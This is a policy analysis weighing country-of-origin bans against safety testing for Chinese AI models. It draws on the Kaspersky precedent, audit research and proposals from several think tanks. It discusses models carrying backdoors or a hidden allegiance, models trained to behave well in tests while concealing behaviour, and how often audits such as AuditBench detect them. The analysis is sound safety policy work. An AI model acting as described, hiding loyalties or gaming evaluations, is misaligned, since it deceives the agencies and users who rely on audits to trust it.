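A government can distrust the state that controls a product's maker without believing that the product is faulty. In June 2024, the US Commerce Department prohibited products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to users' systems. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* presents the ban as a precedent for restricting Chinese AI developers. A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles went further by covering a whole category of technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

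This argument is stronger because audits are weak. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, also stresses how hard backdoors are to find, and a rule based on country of origin does not depend on finding them. Such a rule is easy to apply, and a developer cannot evade it by training a model to behave well in tests.

Dependence is another reason. Lawfare mentions emerging reports that Beijing may control the export of new open-weight models. An agency that had built its systems around Chinese models could keep its copies, but it might lose access to better versions.

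The Kaspersky precedent fits DeepSeek's hosted service well but its downloadable weights poorly. Kaspersky could update software already running on its customers' machines, while DeepSeek cannot access a copy of its model on an agency's servers. According to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. Her argument covers where the data goes, but not behaviour built into the weights.

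Fedasiuk opposes a general ban despite this concern. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a ban broad enough to work could also cover thousands of derivative models whose developers have no connection to Chinese security services. A rule for government purchasing is easier to enforce because agencies choose their own suppliers and can require disclosure in contracts, but they would still have to decide which derivative models count as Chinese.

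### The best case for testing

Testing can catch a dangerous model from any country and clear a safe one that a country rule would exclude. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes the same tests for every capable model, before and after release, with access to the American market for those that pass. It argues that treating Chinese models as too risky and American ones as safe is protectionism disguised as safety. It also answers the objection that China might refuse to submit its models by pointing out that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit theirs before offering them to the Chinese public.

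The proposed tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model could pass all of them and still write worse code for one government than for another. An agency worried about hidden allegiance would need different tests, and nobody has reliable ones yet.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* includes backdoors among the things testers can measure and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a good standard. Blind audits do not support the claim about backdoors, and GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks suggests the prediction is too sweeping. The article's case for publishing results is stronger. Businesses and allies are more likely to accept a restriction if they can see the evidence, and mistaken findings are easier to correct when they are public.

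Published testing requires money and political support. The article estimates that a robust testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. Private companies have not filled the gap. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, and its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that it does not sell directly. Banerjee and Aarne want government research agencies to hire programme managers for work on detecting subverted models. This work could eventually reduce the share of such models that audits miss.

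### Using origin to decide how hard to test

Some proposals use a model's origin to decide how closely to examine it, but they don't accept or reject a model on origin alone. Suppose officials think a Chinese label raises the chance of a hidden allegiance from 1 percent to about 3. Under the decision rule, with the same L and c, an audit would have to catch about 84 percent of hidden allegiances for a clean result to justify using the Chinese model, compared with about 50 percent for a model without that label.

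AuditBench's best tool succeeds 58 percent of the time overall, which would be good enough only for the lower-risk model. It reached 86.6 percent on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in concealment. A competent attacker would presumably avoid making a model that easy to audit. For now, an agency that set this standard honestly would still reject many Chinese models for its most sensitive work, but it would know what kind of evidence could change that decision.

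The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese AI system within 72 hours of its release (CNAS, 2026). It also wants the department to develop testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Three days should be enough for standard tests of hacking skill or resistance to hijacking, but probably not for an open-ended search for a hidden allegiance.

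Reviewers can use a model's lineage, like its publisher's country, to choose which models to examine more deeply. Chang and colleagues suggest using fingerprints to make this choice. They think a resemblance to Qwen could justify further questions but would not automatically establish prohibited ancestry. A reviewer using this method would look more closely at NVIDIA's Qwen-based models.

Fedasiuk would apply a strict rule only where location matters directly. He proposes that federal contractors and others handling controlled information should not use AI that processes data on servers in, or accessible to, adversary countries. For models on American cloud platforms, he prefers requiring minimum scores on safety tests, though he expects many Chinese models to fail. Shopifreaks reports that Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales, suggests a system like film ratings,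 in which each country would classify models by appropriate use. Either approach would let an agency accept a model for translation but reject it for network defence.

If examiners test one country's models more heavily, they will find more faults in those models without knowing whether the faults are unusual. The China Initiative and the inspection of Huawei both illustrate this problem. Testing can also be skewed towards American models. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the UK AI Security Institute's published work covered only American systems until 2026. An agency could fully audit every Chinese model and a random one in five of the others. This would give it a basis for comparison and some chance of finding an allegiance it had no reason to suspect.
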